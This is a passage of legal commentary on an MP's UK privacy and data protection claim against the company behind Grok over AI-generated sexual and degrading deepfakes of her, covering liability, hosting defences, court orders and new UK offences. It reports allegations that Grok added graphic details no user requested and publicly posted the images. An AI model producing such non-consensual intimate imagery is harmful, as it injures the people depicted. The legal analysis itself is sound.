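Smith J found that Stability had infringed some of Getty's trade marks. She did not rule on Getty's main copyright claims, because Getty had abandoned them at the end of the trial. She dismissed the remaining copyright claim, which depended on whether a trained model is itself an "infringing copy" of the pictures used to train it.

On 16 December 2025, in a further ruling in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", a copyright point that no court had considered before. That appeal does not raise the question of who is responsible for what a model generates. She refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks. Two of its three main grounds disputed her findings about its activity in Britain, and the third concerned how she had identified the average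 consumer. As she summarised them, none disputed her reasoning about who controlled the pictures. A party refused permission by the trial judge can still ask the Court of Appeal for it.

The judge hearing Asato's claim about privacy and personal data does not have to follow Smith J's ruling in Getty Images v Stability AI, which concerned trade marks and copyright. Smith J did not have to decide what Stability knew, because trade mark infringement does not require knowledge. She held only that Stability had enough control to be using the marks itself, and did not consider whether it was jointly liable for its users' wrongs.

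Her account of how control is divided is easier to apply to Grok. A developer influences every picture through its training data and filters, however detailed the user's prompt is. That influence is relevant to whether SpaceXSI determined the means of processing Asato's data and whether it took a positive part in misusing her private information. Asato would still have to prove the equivalent facts about Grok.

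The case also shows how that proof could fail. Stability said the watermarks resulted from "wilful contrivance" by Getty, according to a CMS case tracker. Smith J refused to rely on one very clear watermark that Getty had produced in an experiment, because nothing showed that a realistic prompt would have had the same result. Asato has an advantage here because real users generated the pictures of her. If her experts test whether Grok adds sexual details, they will need to use prompts like the ones those users typed.

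### Comparing the tape recorder, Stability's model and Grok

The table compares the features that mattered most in these cases. The Grok entries are for the version on X in January 2026, and some depend on what Asato can prove.

| Feature | Amstrad's recorder | Stability's model | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale or continuing service | A single sale, with no control afterwards | A download, or a service on Stability's own website | A continuing service whose settings the company could change |
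| Knowledge | Amstrad knew that buyers were likely to copy unlawfully | Irrelevant to trade mark infringement | The company knew of widespread abuse, but apparently not of the pictures of Asato |
| Standing instructions | None | Filters on prompts and pictures on Stability's website | A system prompt, filters and, on Asato's account, instructions for rewriting prompts |
| Added content | None, because it copied what was on the tape | Watermarks that users did not want | Graphic details that no user requested, on Asato's account |
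| Publication | The buyer kept the copy | The user received the picture and decided whether to share it | The Grok account posted the picture publicly |

SpaceXSI, like Amstrad, knew in general terms that people were misusing its product, but apparently did not know about each case. Grok and Amstrad's tape recorder have little else in common. Someone who downloads an image model, removes its filters and runs it on a home computer is much more like Amstrad's customers, because the developer can no longer intervene. Even then, Smith J thought that the developer of Stable Diffusion kept some responsibility for what the model had learned.

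Grok's status as a continuing service should not count for too much by itself. A telephone company can disconnect a customer at any time, but few people would call it a partner in every threatening call. Continuing control lets a company prevent misuse and makes doing nothing harder to excuse. The added details and the automatic publication are better evidence against SpaceXSI, because they concern what its system did to Asato.

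Another difference is that Amstrad's customers made the copies themselves, while Grok's users typed an instruction and the company's system made and published the picture. In *Lifestyle Equities*, Lord Leggatt gave issuing instructions on which others then act as an example of procuring a wrong. On that reasoning, the user who typed the prompt seems to have procured the wrong, and SpaceXSI seems more like the one who carried it out. The comparison is imperfect because the people instructed in his example can decide whether to obey, but it still makes it difficult to describe the company as only the supplier of a tool.

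### The architect comparison

Ravi Naik, another of Asato's lawyers, has compared the company to an architect. An architect doesn't lay the bricks or live in the building, but is still to blame if a badly designed staircase collapses, even though somebody else chose to walk up it. Similarly, SpaceXSI made its decisions about Grok before users made any requests, and those decisions affected what happened each time a user made one.

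The best reply to the architect comparison is that a person who falls through a staircase was using it as intended, whereas Asato was the victim of someone else's deliberate abuse. An architect is not usually liable if a tenant lures someone into a flat and attacks her there, even if a different layout would have made the attack harder. An architect's liability for injuries also normally depends on negligence, and Asato has not sued in negligence. Carelessness is not enough for a claim in misuse of private information, as the TalkTalk claimants found.

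That reply is convincing against a claim based only on design. But an architect leaves once the building is handed over, while SpaceXSI continued to operate Grok, and its software helped make every picture. The company would be more like an architect who stayed on to manage the building and whose staff did whatever work the tenants ordered. The architect comparison also fits the data protection claim better than the privacy claim, because Article 25 of the UK GDPR deals directly with design.

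### Recovering a share from the user

If a court held both SpaceXSI and a user liable for the same damage, Asato could recover the full amount from the company. The company could then claim a contribution from the user towards what it had paid her. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, the court sets a share that is just and equitable given each party's responsibility for the damage, up to 100%.

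Suppose a court awarded Asato £20,000 for one video and considered the user three-quarters responsible. She could make SpaceXSI pay the full £20,000, and SpaceXSI could then claim £15,000 from the user. She could not collect the money twice. If the user had disappeared or had no money, SpaceXSI would bear the loss. Article 82 of the UK GDPR works in much the same way for controllers responsible for the same damage.

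The law puts this risk on the wrongdoers because the victim did nothing to cause the harm. Before 1935, winning a judgment against one joint tortfeasor prevented the claimant from suing the others, as Lord Leggatt recalled in *Lifestyle Equities*. Today, Asato does not have to find the users, sue them first or prove how much of the blame belongs to each.

Judges have also said that arguments about relative blame belong in a claim for contribution. In *Fish & Fish*, Lord Neuberger explained that a helper who played a small but more than trivial part remains liable to the victim, and that the court can reflect this lesser role when it divides the damages between the wrongdoers. So even if blaming the users did not free SpaceXSI from liability, the company could still use the same evidence to make them pay most of the damages.

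To sue the users, SpaceXSI would have to identify them. Asato may know only an account name, but SpaceXSI or X may hold payment details for the people who made the requests, because by 11 January the company had limited image generation through Grok's X account to paying subscribers. SpaceXSI is evidently willing to sue users, since it has already sued one Grok user in the United States.

In a contribution claim, SpaceXSI could recover only from someone liable for the same damage, so a user who requested a bikini picture would not have to help pay for a video that somebody else requested. A user could also ask the court to reduce his share for anything the software added. To set that share, the court would have to compare his prompt with the finished picture, and SpaceXSI would probably have to disclose how its system turned one into the other.

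## Removing some images, and the order to prevent new ones

SpaceXSI says it removed the images of Asato that broke its terms. How much that helps the company depends on when the images were removed, who removed them and what stayed online. Published accounts conflict on some of these points.

### What came down and what stayed up

| Date in 2026 | What happened to the images | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
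| After January, exact dates not public | The first reports met with refusal, and two videos later came down | The court filings, according to the BBC |
| Early June | AWO had secured the removal of "the offending images" | Ravi Naik of AWO, as Computer Weekly paraphrased him |
| July | Six of 21 flagged posts were still live | The court filings, according to the BBC |
| 29 October | The company had removed images that broke its terms, including the chloroform video, and left others up | SpaceXSI's defence, according to Reuters |

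If Naik used "the offending images" to mean every flagged post, the June statement, reported in Computer Weekly, was wrong or had gone out of date by July. But Naik may have meant only the videos and the worst pictures, or Asato's lawyers may have found more posts afterwards. The number of posts can also differ from the number of images, since one picture can appear in several posts.

The defence is more consistent with the July count than with a complete removal, because the company's lawyers refer to other images it "allowed to remain available", according to the Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. These may be the same six posts, but neither side has said so. No one has published how long the assault video was online, which would matter more to damages than the number of posts.

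It is also unclear whether SpaceXSI or X refused to remove the images at first and later removed some of them. A user who reports a post on X is complaining to X, so the early refusals probably came from X. If so, SpaceXSI can argue that it should not be held responsible for another company's decisions, and that a report sent to X does not prove that SpaceXSI knew about it. But X account holders can delete their own posts, so if SpaceXSI controls the Grok account, as Asato says it admits, it could have removed the pictures without waiting for X.

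In July, Lucie Audibert, Asato's solicitor, told Computer Weekly that much of the content people had reported to X "was either never taken down or took ages", and that SpaceXSI did not seem very responsive either. She was describing the experience of people who had contacted a takedown service that AWO set up in June, not Asato's own reports. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, made a similar allegation when she sued the company in New York in January. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she said she had asked publicly and privately for images of her to be removed, but the company had failed to remove them.

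### The protection for hosts

British law gives companies that store other people's content a reason to remove unlawful material quickly. Under regulation 19 of *The Electronic Commerce (EC Directive) Regulations 2002*, a service that stores information "provided by a recipient of the service", normally a user, does not have to pay damages for storing it until it knows, or should realise from the facts it has, that the information is unlawful. After that, it keeps this protection only if it acts "expeditiously" to remove the information or block access to it. The protection does not apply if the user was acting under the company's authority or control.

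SpaceXSI is not known to rely on this hosting defence. Reuters did not mention it, and the phrase "neutral bystander", which sounds like a description of a host, is Asato's. The company may have pleaded the defence in an unreported part of the document. It would be an obvious addition to the argument that users are responsible, because it is the main rule in British law that leaves liability for online content with the person who supplied it.

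The wording is a serious obstacle to SpaceXSI's argument. Grok's users provided requests, and some provided photographs, but none provided the finished pictures. If someone had made a picture of Asato with other software and uploaded it to X, X would be storing information that a user had provided. When Grok makes the picture and posts it from its own account, the user has provided only the request and any photograph that came with it.

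SpaceXSI could reply that a person can provide something without creating it, and that the user caused the picture to appear. It could also point out that the neighbouring rules, for companies that transmit information or keep temporary copies, protect only those that do not modify it, while regulation 19 contains no such condition. An ordinary host can therefore crop or compress a photograph without losing its protection. But a cropped photograph is still the user's, whereas a video of an assault generated from a television interview is a new work, particularly if the software added details that nobody requested.

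Regulation 19 covers only liability that results from storage. Even if a court accepted that users provided the images, the regulation would not protect SpaceXSI from liability for generating or publishing them, which are the main subjects of Asato's claim.

X has a better claim to be a host, since it stores what account holders post. But the account here was Grok's, so if SpaceXSI controlled it, X's defence would treat SpaceXSI as the user who provided the images. X would also have to show that it did not control SpaceXSI, which might be harder because of their common ownership. Asato is not suing X in this case, and SpaceXSI cannot rely on a defence that treats it as the source of the content.

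### Neutral and active services

Judges have added a requirement that the host be neutral. In *Google France* (2010), advertisers had paid Google to show their adverts when people searched for brand names such as Louis Vuitton, in some cases to sell imitations. The CJEU held that Google could be protected as a host of those adverts if its conduct was "merely technical, automatic and passive", so that it had no knowledge of or control over what it stored. Taking payment did not disqualify it, but the Court told the French judges to look at any part Google had played in writing the adverts or choosing the search terms.

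SpaceXSI could emphasise the word "automatic", because apparently no employee was involved when Grok made the pictures. But software can be automatic without being passive. If Google could lose its protection by helping to write an advertiser's message, a company whose software rewrote users' requests and then generated images from them would find it hard to keep that protection.

*L'Oréal v eBay* (2011) sets a lower threshold for losing protection. The CJEU held that an online marketplace takes an active role when it helps sellers by improving the presentation of their offers or promoting them, although the offers are still the sellers' own. It added that even a neutral host loses its protection if it is aware of facts from which a "diligent economic operator" should have recognised that something was unlawful. Both rulings are old enough to bind the High Court.

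That second point matters for the posts left up after a complaint. Under regulation 22, a court must consider whether a notice identified its sender, the location of the material and the reason it was unlawful. Asato's public post of 12 January may not have included all three, but a list from her solicitors of 21 posts probably would. SpaceXSI would probably answer that it looked at the remaining pictures and thought them lawful because they were obvious fiction. Mr Justice Eady gave hosts some support in *Bunt v Tilley*, a 2006 defamation case about internet providers, when he said that a host cannot tell whether a post is unlawful without knowing something about the possible defences. A host that reasonably but mistakenly thought a post was lawful might therefore keep its protection, although it is difficult to see how a company could reasonably think that about the assault video.

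### Whether the protection covers data protection claims

Regulation 3 excludes "questions relating to information society services covered by the UK GDPR". An information society service is, roughly, any commercial online service. SCL's *The Electronic Commerce (EC Directive) Regulations 2002 in Practice* took an earlier version of the exclusion literally, to mean that the Regulations did not apply to data protection matters at all. On that reading, a company that breaks data protection law cannot use the hosting defence, even if it removes the material quickly.

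In *Mosley v Google* (2015), Mr Justice Mitting considered the conflict without having to settle it. Max Mosley, the former head of world motor racing's governing body, had won £60,000 from a newspaper that published pictures of him at a private sex party. Copies kept appearing in Google's search results. Google removed the pages he listed, but he wanted it to block the pictures themselves, and he sued under data protection law. Google relied on the European rules protecting temporary copies and forbidding general monitoring. The judge refused to dismiss the claim before trial. He leaned towards reading the two sets of rules together, giving full effect to both where possible, but the parties settled before any court gave a final answer.

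The following year, the Northern Ireland Court of Appeal did decide the point, in the host's favour. In *CG v Facebook Ireland Ltd & Anor* (2016), a convicted sex offender sued over Facebook posts about him. The court held that Facebook was a controller of his data but did not have to pay damages under the data protection act then in force. It reasoned that the European directive on online commerce provided "a tailored solution" for the liability of online services, which the exclusion did not affect. MediaWrites' *Platform liability for misuse of private information* notes that the court stopped short of requiring Facebook to monitor for unlawful posts.

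The same court did hold Facebook liable for misuse of private information over a period of about nine days in 2013. Wills (2017) notes in *The Facebook Ireland cases* that, a day earlier, another Northern Irish court had found Facebook liable for the same wrong over users' posts. These decisions help Asato with any private images that SpaceXSI left online after a complaint, because they show that a company can misuse information somebody else posted. Her argument should be easier for images that Grok itself posted.

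*CG* is SpaceXSI's best authority on the exclusion, but it does not bind an English court, and commentators doubted it at the time. A comment on the media law blog Inforrm (2017) said the case raised questions about how the rules for hosts relate to data protection law. The law has since changed in ways that help each side. Article 2 of the UK GDPR expressly preserves the hosting rules, which would be odd if they could never apply to data protection claims. But regulation 3 provides that the Regulations do not apply to any Act passed after they were made in 2002. Asato can argue that this rules out a hosting defence to claims under the Data Protection Act 2018. SpaceXSI could reply that her right to compensation comes from Article 82 of the UK GDPR, which is not an Act of Parliament. The CJEU sided with claimants in *Russmedia*, but that ruling is only persuasive in Britain.

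How to interpret the exclusion is unsettled, and the court may not need to decide it on these facts. A judge who finds that Grok's pictures were not "provided by" users can reject the hosting defence for both of Asato's claims on that ground alone.

### What removal is worth to each side

Even without the hosting defence, removing images can help SpaceXSI. A picture that is online for a day usually reaches fewer people, and causes less distress, than one that stays up for six months. Asato is also claiming aggravated damages, which depend partly on how the defendant behaved afterwards. Removing the images promptly and completely would count against awarding these damages, while refusing her reports would support an award, if SpaceXSI was the one that refused them.

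The removals also show that SpaceXSI had some control over the posts, but they do not prove that it controlled how Grok made the images. The owner of a wall can paint over graffiti without having been responsible for it, and courts do not want to discourage companies from removing unlawful material. In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), which is persuasive authority in Britain, the CJEU held that a video platform does not become an active participant merely by using technology to detect unlawful uploads.

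A more awkward problem for SpaceXSI is that it judged the images against the ban on pornography in its terms. A picture can comply with that ban and still be an unlawful use of someone's data. If SpaceXSI never asked whether Asato had consented or whether it had a lawful basis for keeping each picture, its review does not show that the remaining ones are lawful.

Removing the images does not change the fact that Grok created them, and deleting a post on X does not necessarily delete the file. SpaceXSI may hold other copies in Grok's app and website, in stored conversations or in material set aside for training. That is one reason Asato wants an order as well as damages.

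### The power to order changes to Grok

Section 167 of the Data Protection Act 2018 lets a court order a controller to take specified steps, or refrain from them, to secure compliance with data protection law. The person whose data is at stake must apply, and the court must be satisfied that someone infringed her rights under that law. The court can still decline to make an order. If it makes one, it decides the terms and can set a deadline. Disobeying the order can be contempt of court, punishable by a fine.

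A court can also make the order against a processor acting on the controller's behalf, which weakens the argument that users are responsible. If SpaceXSI persuaded the judge that the user was the controller and Grok merely carried out his instructions, the company would start to look like the user's processor, and the judge might still be able to make an order against it. To avoid that, SpaceXSI would have to argue that it was neither a controller nor a processor.

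The hosting defence would not block the order either. It applies to damages and other financial remedies, and regulation 20 preserves the right to ask a court to "prevent or stop infringement of any rights". But the section 167 order depends on the data protection claim. If Asato won only on misuse of private information, she would have to ask instead for an injunction under the court's general powers. Published accounts of her claim do not list an injunction.

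Reuters and JURIST also differ on how much the order would prohibit. Reuters reported that Asato wants measures to stop Grok creating "manipulated images" of her. According to JURIST, the order would cover any image of her, so Grok could not even draw a newspaper-style cartoon of her speaking in Parliament.

### How Grok could be made to refuse

The simplest measure would be to block her name. The software could check each request, before and after rewriting it, for "Jess Asato" and obvious variations. Users could easily avoid this check, because the typical request that winter was a reply to a photograph and referred only to "her". The software could catch some of those requests by checking whose post the user was replying to. It would still miss a photograph that someone had saved and uploaded without a name, and it might block requests about another person called Jess Asato.

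Matching her face would catch more. A program would turn photographs of Asato into a set of numbers describing her features, called a template. It would make a template of each face in the photographs users submitted, compare it with hers and refuse the request if the two were close enough. The company could run the same check on finished pictures, in case the model had drawn her from a written description.

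The program would miss some pictures of Asato taken from unusual angles or of poor quality if its threshold were strict, and would block pictures of women who look like her if it were loose. In the nine days to 8 January, the Grok account posted about 490,000 images a day. If each contained one face and the program wrongly matched one face in 100,000, it would wrongly block about five pictures a day. At one in 1,000, it would block about 490. Neither number seems excessive when an error means that someone cannot edit a photograph, but the number of errors would grow with each person added to the list.

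The privacy objection to face matching is stronger. A template used to identify someone is biometric data, which has the same special protection under Article 9 as data about a person's sex life. Asato could consent to the company keeping hers, although she might not want to give it to the company she is suing. But the company would also scan everyone else whose photograph passed through Grok, without asking them. In a 2019 case about police cameras in South Wales, the High Court held that scanning passers-by in this way processed their sensitive data, even though the police deleted the templates of people who did not match. An order meant to enforce data protection law could therefore create a new data protection problem, unless the company found a lawful basis for scanning everyone. The order would also need an exception to its ban on using Asato's data, because a face-matching program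 needs her face to work.

A third approach is for Grok to refuse to produce sexual or degrading edits of any photograph of a real person. This would protect Asato and everyone else without needing a list of names or faces. It would also block some harmless requests, such as those from a swimwear company editing pictures of its own models. The rule would have to cover more than clothing, because a video of a woman being drugged can be abusive even if she is fully dressed.

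Asato wants a ban on training Grok with her data, but this would not have stopped anyone from using her television interview to make the images. An image model can alter a photograph of someone who was not in its training data, because the photograph supplies her appearance. Excluding Asato from future training might make it harder to generate her likeness from her name alone.

### Feasible, but perhaps too broad

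SpaceXSI's reasons for opposing the order are not public, but it would struggle to argue that refusing sexual edits is impossible. In the November statement that Silverman quoted, the company said Grok's protections were meant to reject every request for explicit images of real people. A narrow order would require little more, at least for explicit images, than what the company says it is already trying to do.

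The company could use the same statement to argue that the order is unnecessary. Asato would answer that Grok continued to make such images after the January restrictions, and that a company can loosen voluntary protections whenever it likes, which an order would prevent.

The phrase "effective and permanent" is easier to challenge. Section 167 refers to steps specified in the order, but Asato's wording describes a result and leaves the company to work out how to achieve it. No filter stops every attempt, so SpaceXSI could take every reasonable precaution and still be in contempt because one user got around the filter. Requiring permanence is also a problem, because nobody knows what image software will be able to do in ten years. An order to "delete every copy" could hardly cover pictures that strangers have saved on their own computers.

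Older cases suggest that a court could solve these problems with a more precise order. In *L'Oréal v eBay*, the CJEU held that courts must be able to order online marketplaces to help prevent future infringements as well as end existing ones, provided the measures are proportionate and do not require general monitoring of users. *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019) applied similar reasoning to a Facebook user's insults against an Austrian politician. The Court allowed an order to remove identical posts, and also posts with an equivalent message if the order identified them precisely enough for software to find them without the company making a new legal judgement each time.

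Those limits protect companies that store other people's posts. They fit SpaceXSI less well, because checking what its own software is about to produce differs from monitoring the public. It still matters how precisely an order identifies the pictures to be blocked. In *Mosley*, both sides accepted that Google could block particular pictures without disproportionate effort, as it already did with child abuse images. Asato wants to prevent pictures that do not yet exist, which requires software to assess each new one.

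If Asato proves a breach, a judge seems more likely to grant a narrower order than the one she requested. It might require SpaceXSI to delete the copies it controls, use specified methods to refuse requests for sexual or violent images of her, and test those methods regularly. Such an order would not restrict the cartoonists, and the company could still choose a rule that protects everyone instead of searching every photograph for Asato's face.

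## How Parliament and regulators divide responsibility between users and companies

X and Elon Musk publicly blamed users months before SpaceXSI's lawyers wrote its defence. *Elon Musk's Grok must stop facilitating abuse* (McGlynn, 2026) reports that in early January X warned that "anyone using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 14 January, Musk posted that Grok generates images "only according to user requests", as quoted in Taylor Wessing's *Ofcom investigates X's Grok as scrutiny of deepfakes and nudification tools increases* (2026).

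British criminal law supports SpaceXSI's argument to the extent that it treats the users as offenders. But Parliament has also put duties on platforms and, more recently, created an offence for companies that supply the tools.

| Rule | Who it applies to | In force from | In force when Grok made the images of Asato? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing an intimate image (section 66B) | Whoever intentionally shares it | 31 January 2024 | Yes |
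| Illegal content duties, Online Safety Act | Platforms such as X | 17 March 2025 | Yes |
| Creating an intimate image (section 66E) | Whoever intentionally creates it | 6 February 2026 | No |
| Requesting an intimate image (section 66F) | Whoever intentionally requests it | 6 February 2026 | No |
| Making or supplying an image generator (section 66I) | Developers and suppliers | 29 June 2026 | No |

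### Sharing, creating and requesting

The numbered sections are all from the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, which Parliament has amended several times to deal with deepfakes. Section 66B makes it an offence to share a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" another person in an intimate state, if she does not consent and the sharer does not reasonably believe that she does. The basic offence carries up to six months in prison. Sharing an image to humiliate the victim, or for sexual gratification, carries up to two years.

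Sharing was the only one of the three offences aimed at individuals that anyone could have committed in January. Users are the obvious suspects, because sharing includes making a picture available "by any means", and those who asked Grok for pictures on X knew that it would post them publicly. Section 66D adds that a provider of an internet service "by means of which" someone shares a picture does not count as the person sharing it. SpaceXSI could cite this as a sign that Parliament blames users, not services. But the exemption fits X better than it fits Grok, because if SpaceXSI controlled the Grok account, it posted the pictures as the account holder as well as providing a service.

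Parliament created the offences of creating and requesting purported intimate images (roughly, realistic fakes) in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, but ministers did not bring them into force until 6 February 2026, about four weeks after users began asking for pictures of Asato. Neither offence applies to anything done before that date. Under section 66E, a person commits an offence if he "intentionally creates a purported intimate image of another person" without her consent or a reasonable belief that she consents. Section 66F applies the same conditions to someone who requests such an image, whether or not anyone then makes it.

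The first conviction under the new law came in June, according to Computer Weekly. The offender had uploaded pictures of women and a child to an AI platform to put them in sexually explicit scenes. The authorities found out through monitoring software he had to keep on his phone because of an earlier conviction. Prosecuting the user is consistent with the company's argument that users are responsible.

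These offences support SpaceXSI's view that users are wrongdoers, but not that they are the only ones, because one person's guilt under them is no defence for anyone else. The offences also concern punishment, whereas Asato seeks compensation and an order under rules that require neither a crime nor an intention to commit one.

### Whether the user or the company creates the image

Parliament made requesting an image a separate offence from creating one, so the requester and the creator can be different. If the user is only the requester, the creator might be the company that runs Grok. The law firm Mills & Reeve raised this question about section 66E in *What does the law have to say about Grok* (2026) but did not answer it. The firm added that section 66F would cover the user in any case.

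Clare McGlynn, the law professor who wrote the January article, told the magazine Big Issue that asking Grok for a picture is an example of requesting one. The government has taken a different view. Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, told the House of Lords on 2 March that section 66E bans individuals from "using nudification tools to create intimate images without consent" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On her reading, the user creates the image, using Grok as a tool. That helps SpaceXSI, but a judge would probably give her remark little weight because she made it after Parliament had passed section 66E, in a debate on a different bill.

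The wording of section 66F suggests its drafters were thinking mainly of people who ask other people for deepfakes. It covers requests directed to "a particular person or persons" and requests that people in general can see, and it mentions accepting an offer. A post on X that tags Grok is visible to everyone, so the section covers it. A prompt typed privately into Grok's app is harder to classify, because software is not a person. A court could treat the prompt as a request to the company, which is a person in law, but then SpaceXSI would be the one asked to create the picture. If the court decided that the user had not asked any person, section 66F would not apply and the user could be guilty only as the creator.

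The separate offence has limited significance because it allows for two people but does not require them. One user could commit both offences with one prompt. A prosecutor would also struggle to convict SpaceXSI of creating a picture of Asato, since creation must be intentional and apparently nobody at the company knew about the request.

Section 66F also makes it an offence for a user to ask for a picture to include or exclude "something in particular", such as a pose or a garment, so he is responsible for the details he requests. If he asked only for a bikini and Grok returned a nude, he may not have intentionally requested or created an intimate image, and the company did not intend to create one either. Nobody would then have committed either offence. SpaceXSI could argue that criminal law sometimes leaves a harm without an offender, but the company could still be liable to the woman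 in the picture because data protection law does not require intention.

### Whether a bikini picture is intimate

All these offences depend on whether the picture shows someone in an "intimate state". Under section 66D of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, this includes doing something that a reasonable person would consider sexual, and having all or part of one's breasts, buttocks or genitals exposed. Someone covered only by underwear, or wearing wet or transparent clothing, counts as exposed.

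The section does not mention swimwear, but it exempts anything "of a kind ordinarily seen in public", and bikinis are ordinarily seen on beaches. Without that exception, a picture of someone in a bikini might qualify because part of the body is bare. McGlynn concluded that Grok's underwear pictures could be unlawful but its bikini pictures were not, unless users had combined prompts to produce a clearly sexual scene. A user who asked for a transparent bikini or a sexual pose would therefore be more likely to have broken the law than one who only typed "put her in a bikini".

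The video of Asato, in which men drug her while she is fully dressed, is horrifying but may not show her in an intimate state. If pulling up her clothing exposed her underwear, that detail could bring the video within the definition, and Asato says no user requested it.

Some of the pictures in her case may therefore have broken no criminal law even if someone had made them after February. Her civil claim could still succeed, since a picture can misuse a person's data without being a crime. But SpaceXSI has a reasonable point about plain bikini pictures, because Parliament considered where to draw the line and chose not to criminalise them.

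### The offence of supplying the tools

On 12 January, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised to make it an offence for companies to supply tools "designed to create non-consensual intimate images", which she described as "targeting the problem at its source", according to Westminster Brief's *Social Media*. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* fulfilled this promise by adding section 66I to the 2003 Act. It is now an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing, including an online service, "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and a director who consented to or connived in the company's offence is also guilty.

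Hanson and Levitt (2026), the two ministers handling the bill in the Lords, told an opposition peer in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the ban would target those who "design and supply" the tools and profit from them, not the individuals who use them. If SpaceXSI's argument is that a developer is never responsible for what users request, Parliament has now rejected it for at least some tools.

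Ministers gave different accounts of whether the offence covering nudification tools would apply to a general-purpose system like Grok. On 14 January, Baroness Lloyd told the Lords that tools "not designed solely or principally" to make non-consensual images would fall outside the offence, according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* (2026). The online safety charity SWGfL called a test based on primary purpose an "obvious and significant loophole", because a company could present nudification as one feature among many. By 2 March, the government had changed its position. Levitt said the offence would apply to a tool made or supplied for generating intimate images "irrespective of whether that is a primary purpose", and that it would cover AI models and bots.

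The final text requires a court to decide whether a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would think the company made or supplied the thing for that use. It has no primary-purpose test. The government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* refers to any tool that "can generate" such pictures, which is too broad because most image editors can. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) describes the target as software "designed to strip clothes from images of real people", which is narrower than the wording requires.

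A general-purpose tool is therefore not automatically exempt, but its being general-purpose counts in the company's favour. A reasonable person would not think that a company sells ordinary photo-editing software for making fake nudes. The early January version of Grok would have been harder to defend, because it had a "spicy" setting and permissive instructions, and news outlets had widely reported how people were using it. A supplier has a defence if it proves that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using its tool to make intimate images without consent. For the current version, SpaceXSI could rely on the restrictions it added later, and a court would then have to examine the filters, which users do not control.

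SpaceXSI is also an American company, and for acts committed abroad the offence covers only UK nationals and bodies formed under UK law. Prosecutors would therefore have to show that it committed the offence in England and Wales, perhaps by supplying Grok to people there. Levitt acknowledged this limit when another peer challenged her, and said that regulation could reach further than criminal law.

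Asato cannot rely on section 66I, which came into force more than five months after the images appeared. The company might argue that Parliament would not have needed a new offence if developers were already responsible for what users made. That argument would have some force in a criminal trial, but it is weak in her case because a gap in criminal law does not imply a gap in data protection law, which already put duties on companies.

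SpaceXSI could find other support in the parliamentary record. The Lords voted by 145 to 121 against requiring online services to assess whether people could use them to create or share child sexual abuse material, after the government said the duty would duplicate the Online Safety Act. A minister said in January that most AI systems "should be regulated at the point of use", according to another extract in Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* (2026). In British policy, however, that phrase usually means that existing regulators supervise how organisations in their fields use AI, not that users bear the legal responsibility.

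### Why Ofcom is investigating X

The Online Safety Act 2023 applies to services, regardless of who made the content on them. It mainly covers search services, publishers of pornography and platforms where users share material with each other. A platform must assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps to keep people from seeing the most serious kinds, including non-consensual intimate images. It must also remove illegal content swiftly once it knows about it.

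According to *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, AI-generated material that users share on a platform counts as "user-generated content". This label only determines which material the platform has duties about, so X is responsible for dealing with a shared picture even if software produced it. SpaceXSI might quote the label as evidence that the law regards Grok's pictures as the users' work, but the label doesn't establish that.

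Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act. It contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Ofcom (2026) said it would examine, among other things, whether X had reassessed the risks before making significant changes to its service, and whether it had regard to protecting users from breaches of privacy law. Ofcom is investigating X's provider, X Internet Unlimited Company, not SpaceXSI.

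On 3 February, Ofcom explained that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it does not let users interact with each other, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. Even when a chatbot is covered, the Act may not apply to everything it produces. Ofcom concluded that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. It was still considering whether SpaceXSI had broken a separate rule requiring age checks for pornography.

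Ofcom's decision to investigate X therefore doesn't show whether SpaceXSI was to blame. Simmons & Simmons noted that even the investigation of X would not cover the use of Grok to create the pictures, because creating them was not yet an offence in force or on the Act's list of priority offences. Ofcom is examining how X dealt with the risk that people would see illegal pictures, whereas Asato's main complaint is about how Grok came to make them.

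### Closing the gap for chatbots

Ministers used the Crime and Policing Act to address part of this gap. In the March debate recorded by Parallel Parliament, Levitt said an amendment would let ministers extend the Online Safety Act to more chatbots later. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) reported that chatbots such as Grok are now required to protect users from illegal content, while MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) said only that they were "set to be brought into scope". MLex's wording matches Levitt's account better, and nobody appears to have reported that the government has used the power.

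The government also moved to make creating and requesting intimate images priority offences, which would require platforms to assess and reduce the risk of people using their services to commit them. On a service like X, a user can commit the offence by typing a post to Grok, so the platform would have to consider how people make images as well as how the images spread.

Other new measures deal with pictures that already exist. The 2026 Act requires platforms to take down intimate images within 48 hours of a report, and in September Ofcom warned companies that they had only weeks left to adopt measures against the spread of illegal deepfakes. Ofcom had proposed hash matching, in which software gives a known picture a digital fingerprint and looks for copies. This can stop someone reposting a known picture of Asato, but it cannot recognise a new one generated by Grok.

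### Why victims cannot sue under the Online Safety Act

Platforms answer to Ofcom for these duties, not to the people in the pictures. Ofcom judges whether a company's systems are good enough but does not tell it which posts to remove. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to block the service. Ofcom cannot resolve individual complaints, so it could fine X heavily over the Grok images without Asato receiving anything. McGlynn, who gave evidence to Parliament in 2021, had warned that victims would have to "sit back, watch and wait".

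Prosecuting users often does little for the victim either. Mills & Reeve pointed out that the law is difficult to enforce against the many people who used Grok in this way. Even a conviction may leave the offender with the pictures. Baroness Owen, a Conservative peer who has campaigned for stronger laws, told the Lords about a journalist's research on 98 image-abuse offences prosecuted in magistrates' courts over six months. Only three had led to an order depriving the offender of property such as the device he used. Levitt accepted that only a fraction of victims go through the criminal courts and promised a review of the orders available to them in civil and criminal courts.

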